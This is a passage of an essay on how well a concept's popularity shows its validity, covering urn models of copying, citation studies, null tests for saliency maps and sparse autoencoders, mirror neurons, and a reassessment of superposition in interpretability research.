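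The two problems need different remedies. Asking outsiders helps with the first problem, but outsiders also copy, and they are often less able to check what they copy.

### Two equally good concepts in an urn

A simple model shows how much copying alone can affect uptake. Two equally good concepts start with one user each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each picks a concept with probability proportional to its number of users. This is like starting with one white and one black ball in an urn, then repeatedly drawing a ball at random and putting it back with another of the same colour.

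The first newcomer chooses A with probability 1/2. If so, A has two of the three uses, and the second newcomer chooses it with probability 2/3. The chance that both choose A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance that both choose B is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. If each had tossed a coin instead, the chance of one of each would have been 1/2.

The same pattern holds for any number of newcomers. If $k$ of $n$ newcomers choose A, the probability of their doing so in one particular order, and the number of possible orders, are

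$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

Multiplying these gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$. So after 1,000 newcomers, every result from 0 to 1,000 choices of A is equally likely. In about one run in five, one concept gets at least 90% of the choices. A's share ends between 45% and 55% in only one run in ten, whereas fair coin tosses would land in that range more than 99% of the time. If five separate fields went through this process, A's shares, from lowest to highest, would average 17%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 83%.

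Much of this depends on what the first few people choose. If eight of the first ten newcomers choose A, A has about a 97% chance of staying ahead in the long run, even though B is just as good.

Now suppose one of the two concepts, A or B, is better, and a researcher who tries both prefers the better one 60% of the time. Five researchers try both, and three prefer A. If A and B seemed equally promising beforehand, the odds that A is better are now only 1.5 to 1. Another 995 researchers then copy earlier choices, and A ends up with 900 of the 1,000 uses. The odds are still 1.5 to 1, because the copying would have looked the same whichever concept was better. If all 1,000 had tried both, even a narrow result of 510 to 490 for A would have given odds of more than 3,000 to 1.

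### The music market

The history of a research field can't be rerun the way an urn experiment can. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this problem by creating several histories of an artificial music market at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download for free.

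A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues used this group's downloads as their measure of a song's quality. The others were each placed in one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, sorted from most to least downloaded for people in the eight worlds.

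*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the original results beside those of its own model. Inequality in the table is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, or between two random halves of the group that saw no counts.

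| Experiment | Inequality without counts | Inequality with counts | Unpredictability without counts | Unpredictability with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Column, sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone who saw only one world would have thought its participants largely agreed about music, and could easily have invented a reason why the top song deserved to win.

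Quality still mattered, though. Part of the explanation is Krumme and colleagues' finding that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they kept a song once they had heard it. To add this second step to the urn, suppose newcomers try a concept in proportion to its past use, then keep it with a probability that depends on how good it is. The better concept wins eventually, but it may take a very long time. If the worse concept starts with 90 uses and the better one with 10, and people keep the better one twice as often, it catches up after roughly 1,600 total uses. If people keep the better one 60% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time, catching up takes more than 10 million.

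### Can popularity correct itself?

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, is more optimistic. For an inferior option to keep its lead, the next person must choose it with a probability at least as high as its current share. The simple urn only just meets this condition, since the two are always equal. Suppose instead that 15% of people would choose the inferior option independently, but 95% of the first users happened to. If later people go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose it. Its share falls, so the next group sees a weaker signal, and the lead disappears.

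Van de Rijt went back to the music data and compared the first and second halves of each world's downloads. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the second half matched the quality ranking better. In the first experiment, the correlations were 0.57 to 0.69 in the first half and 0.73 to 0.81 in the second, which is about as high as in a sample of people who saw no download counts.

Salganik and Watts had also deceived participants in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 people. They let two worlds run normally, then reversed the displayed ranking, so that the most popular song swapped places with the least popular, and so on. For most songs the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt looked at 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse one. In every pair, the worse song's lead was shrinking when the experiment stopped.

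For a longer test, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to make seven choices, such as between two pieces of art or two ideas for helping the environment. The option that most people liked less started with a false 93% of the votes, but it lost this lead in all seven cases. In another version, participants saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, so many never saw the option with fewer votes. Here the inferior option locked in for two of the seven choices. Van de Rijt compares this with science, where people come across the work of famous scholars in textbooks and lectures and may never find an obscure alternative.

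Interpretability seems closer to the version with restricted exposure. Hearing a song takes a few minutes, but finding out whether a concept helps with one's own research can take weeks, so few people try several. Newcomers learn the field from a few guides, which can direct attention to the wrong paper, as happened with activation patching. A shared vocabulary also becomes more useful as more people learn it, which wasn't true of the songs. A researcher may sensibly write "residual stream" just because readers will understand it. That benefit is real, but a rival term would have had it too if it had caught on first.

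The music experiment doesn't show how large these effects are in interpretability, and we can't repeat it there because the field has only one history. The closest substitute for a second history is independent invention. Two groups applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, and if neither knew about the other's work, that is better evidence that the technique was worth having than a hundred later papers by people who learned it from the same tutorial.

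### Citations to findings that failed to replicate

Uptake may also be a poor guide to truth for reasons other than copying. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from leading journals that three large projects had tried to replicate. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year.

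The gap stayed about the same after the failed replications came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read about 2,000 later citations to papers that had failed to replicate, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. They suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, which then attract more attention, but they say they can't tell from their data what caused the gap.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the study, points out that the press release was wrong to claim that nonreplicable papers are cited "153 times more". The post also quotes a more serious objection from Carol Ting, that one replication with a disappointing p-value doesn't make the original finding false. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) supports Ting's objection. It applied 13 ways of judging success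 to its replications, and the estimated success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

Citations do fall somewhat after a paper fails to replicate, but most of them remain. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that publication of the failure was associated with an average 14% fall in citations.

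The figures don't apply to a descriptive concept, which has no single effect for a second laboratory to look for. They are more relevant to claims that researchers make with such concepts. Someone could collect the papers published since 2023 that use causal tracing to choose which layer of a model to edit, and count how many mention Hase and colleagues' evidence that it is a poor guide. The study also gives a reason to survey researchers, not just count citations. Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the results fairly well, and the papers they expected to fail had more citations. So researchers may know that some popular findings in their field are shaky even though their citations don't show it.

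### How a weak claim became a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among them.

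Four heavily cited papers with experimental data supported the claim, and all came from the same laboratory. Six others weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which together had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four that supported the claim. Obscure authorship cannot fully explain why the other six were cited so rarely, since two of them came from the same laboratory as the four supporting papers.

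Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21, although nobody had refuted the critical data. Of the citation chains that support the claim, 95% pass through four review articles by one research group, and those articles contained no new data. This is the urn's kind of circularity, with hundreds of papers relying on a few experiments. Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that β amyloid might appear early in the disease, and a later one cited it for the "fact" that the protein comes before other damage.

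The other kind of circularity was present too. Because they accepted the claim, some researchers engineered animals or cells to overproduce β amyloid as models of the disease. Papers about these models cited the supportive data 31 times and the critical data once. Other authors then cited the models in support of the claim, although a mouse engineered to make the protein can't show whether patients' muscles make it. Eight of nine successful grant applications that Greenberg obtained contained similar distortions, so researchers were also using the claim to get funding for more work based on it.

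Greenberg studied belief in the claim and did not test whether it is true. One case also can't show how common the problem is. Other researchers have found similar patterns, but they too tended to look where they already had doubts. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. These studies cited each other constantly, but only twice cited an article questioning whether the operation works. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* followed chains of citations for claims about food and water to see how many end at a paper that gives no source or doesn't make the claim.

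Greenberg's case resembles interpretability in some uncomfortable ways. A few groups write many of the field's best-known papers and introductions. SAEs are also roughly equivalent to the engineered mice, since training makes an SAE produce sparse descriptions whether or not the network itself works that way. But interpretability researchers can repeat many experiments on open models within days, whereas muscle samples from patients with a rare disease are hard to get. That makes contrary evidence easier to produce, but people still have to cite it, and in the myositis research hardly anyone did, even though it had existed for over a decade.

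A claim-by-claim map would be feasible for interpretability. A good first claim to map is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which Yin and Steinhardt's experiments later narrowed. The map would show how many papers still state the broad version, and whether they cite an experiment or just another paper's introduction that repeats the claim. It would have to include blog posts and company websites, since much of the field's discussion takes place there.

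### Uses that can fail

A defender of uptake can reply that using a concept often tests it. Nothing goes wrong when somebody downloads a bad song, but an engineer who relies on a false idea may end up with a tool that doesn't work.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely the use was to succeed even if the idea behind it was wrong. Suppose a tool works 90% of the time if the idea is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of the idea by 90/80, or 1.125. If the tool would work only 10% of the time with a wrong idea, each success would multiply the odds by 9. About 19 independent successes in the first case give as much support as one in the second.

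ROME's edits work at almost any layer, whatever causal tracing indicates about where the fact is stored, so their success does little to confirm the tracing. The investigation of why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian is a better test of the explanations it relied on, because the search of the training data would probably have found nothing if those explanations of the model's activations had been misleading.

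The calculation also assumes that failures become known. If 20 groups try a concept and only the three that succeed write about it, their papers look like three successes out of three. Greenberg noticed that even researchers who had published negative results hardly ever cited them again. The Google DeepMind team's published failures with SAEs are unusually valuable because they supply some of the attempts that a count of successful papers leaves out.

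The defender might also point to adoption by outsiders, such as Fu and colleagues, who used the induction task to improve a new type of language model. They had no obvious reason to care whether interpretability researchers were right about induction heads, and they could have dropped the task if it hadn't exposed a real weakness. Adoption by outsiders like these deserves more weight than adoption by the concept's inventors and their students. By the same reasoning, insiders' negative results, such as those on SAE probes, also deserve extra weight.

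But outsiders with no stake in a concept may still use it without checking it. If they use it because it is famous, they add nothing to what the early adopters knew. Outsiders may even be too generous, which is one possible reading of Mosbach and colleagues' survey.

So uptake is independent evidence when the adopters were willing to reject the concept, looked at something besides its popularity, and used it in a way that would probably have failed if it were wrong. They or somebody else must also have been likely to report a failure. Common kinds of uptake differ a great deal in how well they meet these conditions:

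| Kind of uptake | Could the adopters easily have rejected the concept? | Did they check it for themselves? | Would a wrong idea have shown up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing it as background | Often not | Usually not | No |
| Using the term because readers know it | Not without cost | No | No |
| Extending it in work that other believers review | Often not | Partly | Seldom |
| Building a tool that would work anyway | Yes | They checked the tool | No |
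| Repeating the finding on another model, whatever the result | Usually | Yes | Often |
| Choosing it after a fair comparison with simpler methods | Usually | Yes | If it made the method worse |
| Acting on it and confirming the result by other means | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The answers describe typical cases, and a reviewer would need to check actual ones. A random sample of perhaps 30 papers that use a concept would be enough. The reviewer would ask their authors what alternatives they tried and what result would have made them give up the concept. The reviewer should also look for people who tried the concept and abandoned it. They may be hard to find, since many will have published nothing about it, but their judgement is as informative as that of people who kept using it.

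## Hype: names, publicity and missing null tests

Researchers who examine a concept for themselves may still adopt it for bad reasons. Its name can suggest more than anyone has measured, and they can mistake a striking picture for an explanation. A null test, which checks whether a method gives equally good-looking results where there is nothing to find, would often reveal the problem, but researchers sometimes run one only after the method has become popular.

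### Wishful names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a program is meant to do as if it already did it. The best-known example, quoted in the blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), is a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". The programmer has assumed what still needs to be shown, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

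The essay *Truly Part of You* repeats another of McDermott's examples. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program runs as before but no longer seems to know anything about happiness.

Four decades later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described the same habit under the name "suggestive definitions". A new technical term with an everyday meaning can imply claims that nobody has argued for. "Reading comprehension", for example, came to mean accuracy on particular datasets. In one of these, made from news stories, researchers found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions. Such a term is hard to get rid of because later papers confuse readers whether they keep it or replace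 it. Lipton and Steinhardt include their own papers among the bad examples, and they don't want to ban suggestive names, which can usefully record where an idea came from.

The "auto-interpretability score" is a good candidate for McDermott's test. The research group EleutherAI estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, where "interpreting" means that a language model reads passages on which an SAE feature is active and writes a short description. The score measures how well a language model can use that description to predict where else the feature is active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* objects that this makes it hard to separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature. The score also doesn't measure what the feature does in the network, because computing it doesn't involve changing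 the feature and observing the output. If it were called an "activation-prediction score", a high result would still be useful, but few people would take it to mean that anyone had interpreted the network.

"Feature" is a harder case. Researchers train an SAE to produce a dictionary, and calling its entries features implies that the network itself represents those things. Some papers call the entries "latents", which leaves the question open. It should stay open, because even the best of the four SAE designs in a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues found only 43% of the true features. The other three found less than 10% but reconstructed the activations about as well. However, "SAE feature" is now so common that avoiding it would also confuse readers, as we would expect from Lipton and Steinhardt's argument.

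### Demonstrations and interests

A good demonstration can have the same effect as a good name. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, because the company had strengthened one SAE feature. The effect was real and anyone could see it within a minute, but one feature chosen for its vivid effect couldn't show how well steering works for other concepts. On the AxBench benchmark, ordinary prompting later did far better than steering with SAE features.

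Such a demonstration is also publicity for the company's product. AI companies benefit if customers and governments believe that somebody can look inside a model and check it, and some of the best-known interpretability research comes from those companies. Funders may want to show that their money has produced something. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that attention, citation counts and business opportunities draw researchers away from careful scholarship, though they call this speculation. Nobody seems to have measured how much such interests affect the uptake of interpretability concepts. Companies do sometimes publish results that go against their interests, as Google DeepMind did when it reported its own disappointing results with SAEs. It is reasonable to ask for a null test when a company or funder benefits from a finding, but if the finding has passed one, that benefit is a poor reason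 to reject it.

### Saliency maps on a random network

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the network's score for, say, "bird". It measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, computes nearly the same thing but discards negative values on the way back through the network. By 2018 there were many such methods, and visual appeal had often guided their development.

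In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They took Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting nearest the output. By the last stage, everything the network had learned was gone, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels. A network can reach over 95% accuracy on such a training set only by memorising it, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

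Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. In one example, an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a random one. A doctor shown only the trained network's map could easily have taken it for the model's reasoning.

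Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values had lost almost all resemblance to the original. The formula for gradient times input explains why:

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel is multiplied by its own gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network has learned. The digit's shape still appears in the result because it was already in the image. Guided backpropagation behaves more like an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and an edge detector produce strikingly similar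 outputs.

Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the weights or the labels, but the map could still be wrong. A method that fails might still reveal something about the network's architecture. The researchers admit that their measures of similarity don't fully capture how people see images, and they present the work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

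Later work gave some reason for that caution. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. It tested networks on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. Calling guided backpropagation a failed method is therefore too simple, but it would still have misled anyone using it on bone X-rays, even though it passes on some other images.

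Researchers have also taken up the null test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, introduces a new kind of image classifier and reports that its saliency maps changed a great deal under the randomisation test. This is a good kind of uptake by the standards set out earlier, because the maps could have failed the test.

### Sparse autoencoders on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of several versions of each:

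- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a control in which the weights were the trained ones but every token got a new random vector each time it appeared

For each SAE, they had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 randomly chosen features. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched the description. Its answers produced an auto-interpretability score, on which guessing would give 0.5.

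In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations with broadly similar accuracy for trained and randomised networks. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, so the problem was worst in the larger models, where researchers most want to use SAEs.

It may seem odd that a random network contains anything to describe. But text already has a sparse structure, since any particular word appears only occasionally, and a random network need not destroy it. Suppose the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zero entries and $D$ turns that list into a shorter vector. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

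$$Wx=(WD)z$$

This is the same sparse list with a different dictionary, $WD$, which an SAE may be able to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. Features in later layers were less tied to single tokens in trained models, but mostly stayed tied to one or a few in randomised ones. They therefore conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They tested only one family of models and used a single model to write the descriptions.

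Replies to the LessWrong question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* mostly accepted the result but saw it as a problem with the score rather than with SAEs. A description like "active on the word 'span'" is about the easiest to get right, so an SAE full of single-token features will score well. One reply noted that Anthropic ran a similar test in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The team found many single-token features, couldn't make sense of most of the others, and concluded that training had created a richer structure.

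Anthropic's scores separated the trained one-layer model from the random one, so the null test wasn't entirely missing. Researchers then moved to bigger models and relied more on average scores, because nobody can read a hundred thousand features, but they didn't repeat the test. A method that passes a null test in a toy model may fail it in a large one.

Korznikov and colleagues later randomised the SAE instead of the network. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to their random starting points, and trained the rest as usual. On trained language models, these handicapped SAEs did almost as well as normal ones:

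| Measure | Normal SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is more worrying, because we might have expected the first three measures to drop sharply. However, one of the handicapped versions is less random than it sounds. It lets each dictionary direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so a good deal of learning is possible. The versions with completely fixed parts are a cleaner test, and their interpretability scores also stayed high.

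### What remained of mirror neurons

Neuroscience has had the same problem for longer. In 1991 researchers in Parma noticed that some neurons in a monkey's motor areas fired both when the monkey grasped an object and when it watched a person do so. They described the cells in 1992 and named them "mirror neurons" in 1996. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), scientists and popular writers soon used them to explain empathy, altruism, autism and speech. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran predicted they would do for psychology what DNA had done for biology.

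Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, counted 4,054 studies of mirror neurons between 1996 and 2024, with a peak of 307 in 2013. A funder judging by those counts in 2013 would have seen mirror neurons as one of the most successful concepts in neuroscience.

The Parma group had also proposed that mirror neurons let a monkey understand what another individual is doing. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, objected that nobody had clearly defined the term. Some researchers used it to mean perceiving a movement, others identifying its goal, and others working out the person's intentions. Evidence that mirror neurons help perceive movements could therefore be mistaken for evidence that they help work out intentions.

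In 2009 Gregory Hickok, a cognitive scientist, proposed something close to a null test for claims about mirror neurons. If the same neurons are needed for producing speech and for understanding it, damage to them should impair both. Hickok collected studies of patients with damage to areas involved in producing speech and found that they could still understand speech. Yet the number of papers published each year on mirror neurons kept growing for another four years.

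Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed the following decade of research. Brain areas containing mirror neurons help to distinguish simple aspects of an action, such as types of grip, but don't appear to help with inferring intentions. There is strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements. The motor system helps listeners tell speech sounds apart in noisy conditions, but it is unclear whether mirror neurons contribute. Studies looking for a "broken mirror" in autism have not found one.

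Those findings are respectable, and Heyes and Catmur think the research should continue. In a passage quoted on the blog What Literature Knows About Your Brain, they write that mirror neurons "are yet to fulfill their true promise". The original observation was sound, but the hype was about an interpretation of it. A reviewer who had asked for separate evidence for the observation and the interpretation could have supported the research without accepting the interpretation.

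The backlash also distorted uptake. Quanta Magazine reports that the number of papers on mirror neurons had roughly halved by 2020. Vittorio Gallese, one of the discoverers, says that researchers now avoid the term for fear of rejection, and some write "action activation network" instead. The paper count probably overstated the concept's value before 2013 and may understate related work since.

### Surging and stalling

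The critic Zach Furman thinks interpretability keeps repeating this pattern. He says saliency maps, the study of single neurons and SAEs each became popular through hype, then stalled when later work showed that the insights were mostly noise, easy to fake or true only in selected cases. Furman calls this potentially "negative progress", because researchers spend their time disproving claims they should never have believed. Other machine learning researchers can get by with loose methods because bad ideas eventually fail on public benchmarks, but no benchmark measures whether anyone understands a network.

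In Furman's best example, researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to an old microprocessor, the 6502. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how it processes information.

A defender can reply that finding such failures is how an exploratory field corrects itself. People who use SAEs have done much of the work to expose the method's problems. Chanin, for instance, audited a standard set of SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Corrections have also come fairly quickly. Guided backpropagation was four years old when Adebayo and colleagues tested it, and Heap and colleagues published their first results less than two years after Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs. By comparison, Hickok's critique came 13 years after mirror neurons got their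 name.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests that guided backpropagation failed, and trained networks yield more complex SAE features than random ones, so "mostly noise" is also too harsh a summary. Furman concedes that the charge is perhaps a bit harsh and that SAEs may still hold some promise.

But the defence works only if the correction could not reasonably have come sooner, and Furman's argument is stronger on this point. Null tests take little time or computing power. Randomising a network's weights takes seconds, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor to train each SAE. Adebayo and colleagues had published the general method in 2018, five years before SAEs became popular. If researchers had learned from earlier mistakes, they would have been using random baselines routinely by then. Reviewers can still insist on one for any paper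 that relies on an average score.

More demanding tests are harder to arrange. One suggestion is to try interpretability methods on networks whose workings are already known, as was done with the microprocessor. Furman supports this but points out that researchers can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network has learned. They could force a network to learn a particular algorithm, but it may then not resemble the networks they care about.

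## A widely adopted concept in doubt: superposition

Interpretability researchers adopted superposition, the idea that unrelated features share neurons, although they had no large network they already understood to check it against. It was their main reason for training sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, one of the people who first proposed superposition wrote that the idea was mostly wrong about neurons.

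### The cat and car neuron

*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described the most famous polysemantic neuron. It belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The usual account, as in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, was that nobody could find a similarity between cats and cars that would explain this. In 2023 a paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread cited the same neuron when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study.

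*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a clear car detector fed into several neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata, who had found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. They called this superposition, and this circuit was the paper's only example.

### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed how such storage could work. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

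$$\hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b)$$

The matrix $W$ compresses the input, $W^{T}$ expands the result, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When each feature was rarely active, the networks learned to store more features than they had dimensions.

The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose arrows of length 1 for dog, apple, heart, boat and lamp point, in that order, to the corners of a regular pentagon. The network checks for a concept by measuring how far the current vector points along that concept's arrow. If only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for dog, 0.31 for its neighbours apple and lamp, and −0.81 for heart and boat. An offset of −0.31 then leaves 0.69 for dog and no positive reading for any other concept, so two numbers are enough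 to pick out one of five concepts.

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. If the dog arrow points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's values match the readings above, so it reacts to all five concepts.

The scheme fails when "dog" and "heart" are present together. Their arrows partly cancel, leaving each with a reading of 0.19, which the offset removes. "Apple" lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, so the network outputs only "apple". Superposition is therefore useful only if features seldom coincide. If the five features occur independently, two or more coincide on about one input in 1,000 when each is present on 1% of inputs, but on almost half of inputs when each is present on 30%.

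A network with too few neurons would benefit from representing things that rarely occur together in the same neuron, even if they have nothing else in common. Cats' faces and car fronts seemed a good example. But the toy models showed only that networks can do this. Their compressed vector is also more like a transformer's residual stream than a layer of neurons, because the network applies no threshold to it before computing the output.

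### The research that followed

The argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was that if neurons mix features arbitrarily, researchers have to separate the features before studying anything else. Researchers mostly trained SAEs on language models, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the original image classifier, where the SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

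Opinion had shifted well before Cammarata's essay. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from September 2026, reports that different teams mapping the same model had found different features, and that features which had seemed crisp turned out to be vague. SAEs had also performed worse than simpler tools in many practical tests. None of this refutes superposition, since a network could have features in superposition that SAEs are bad at separating.

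Arora, Wu and colleagues made a more direct challenge in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They found that neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers describe the model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. If so, researchers can get a sparse description, one of the main attractions of SAEs, without training a second network.

### Cammarata's rereading

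Cammarata went much further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He argues that the field misread its best-known evidence and that researchers can study most neurons directly, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

He started with the cat and car neuron. After years of seeing the same grid of images, he spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. It also reports a revision of 30 October, in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

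People can easily find a theme in almost any list after the fact. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, unintentionally illustrates this in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that the unifying concept might be things manufactured in Italy. A proposed theme should have to predict cases beyond those that suggested it. The V shape does fairly well on this test, since pool tables are neither cats nor cars. A null test would mix images from several unrelated neurons and measure how often people find an equally convincing theme.

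Cammarata also withdraws the car and dog circuit. He now says no later neuron reads "car" back out of the dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape. This withdrawal seems more damaging than the V shape, because it concerns superposition itself and not just one neuron that looked polysemantic.

His alternative is recursive generalization, which first appeared in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper he had worked on. As a neuron develops during training, it comes to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think its inputs were unrelated.

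A long enough chain of related steps can connect nearly anything, which makes this idea hard to test. Watching the neuron during training helps, because the intermediate steps should appear in order. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original design and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. He reports that they began responding to features related to the ones they already detected.

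The best test in the essay varies network size. If superposition is right, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things, but if networks simply generalise, smaller ones should have coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of one for each of several kinds. Cammarata improved the design of InceptionV1 without changing its size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones were coarser but did not mix more unrelated things.

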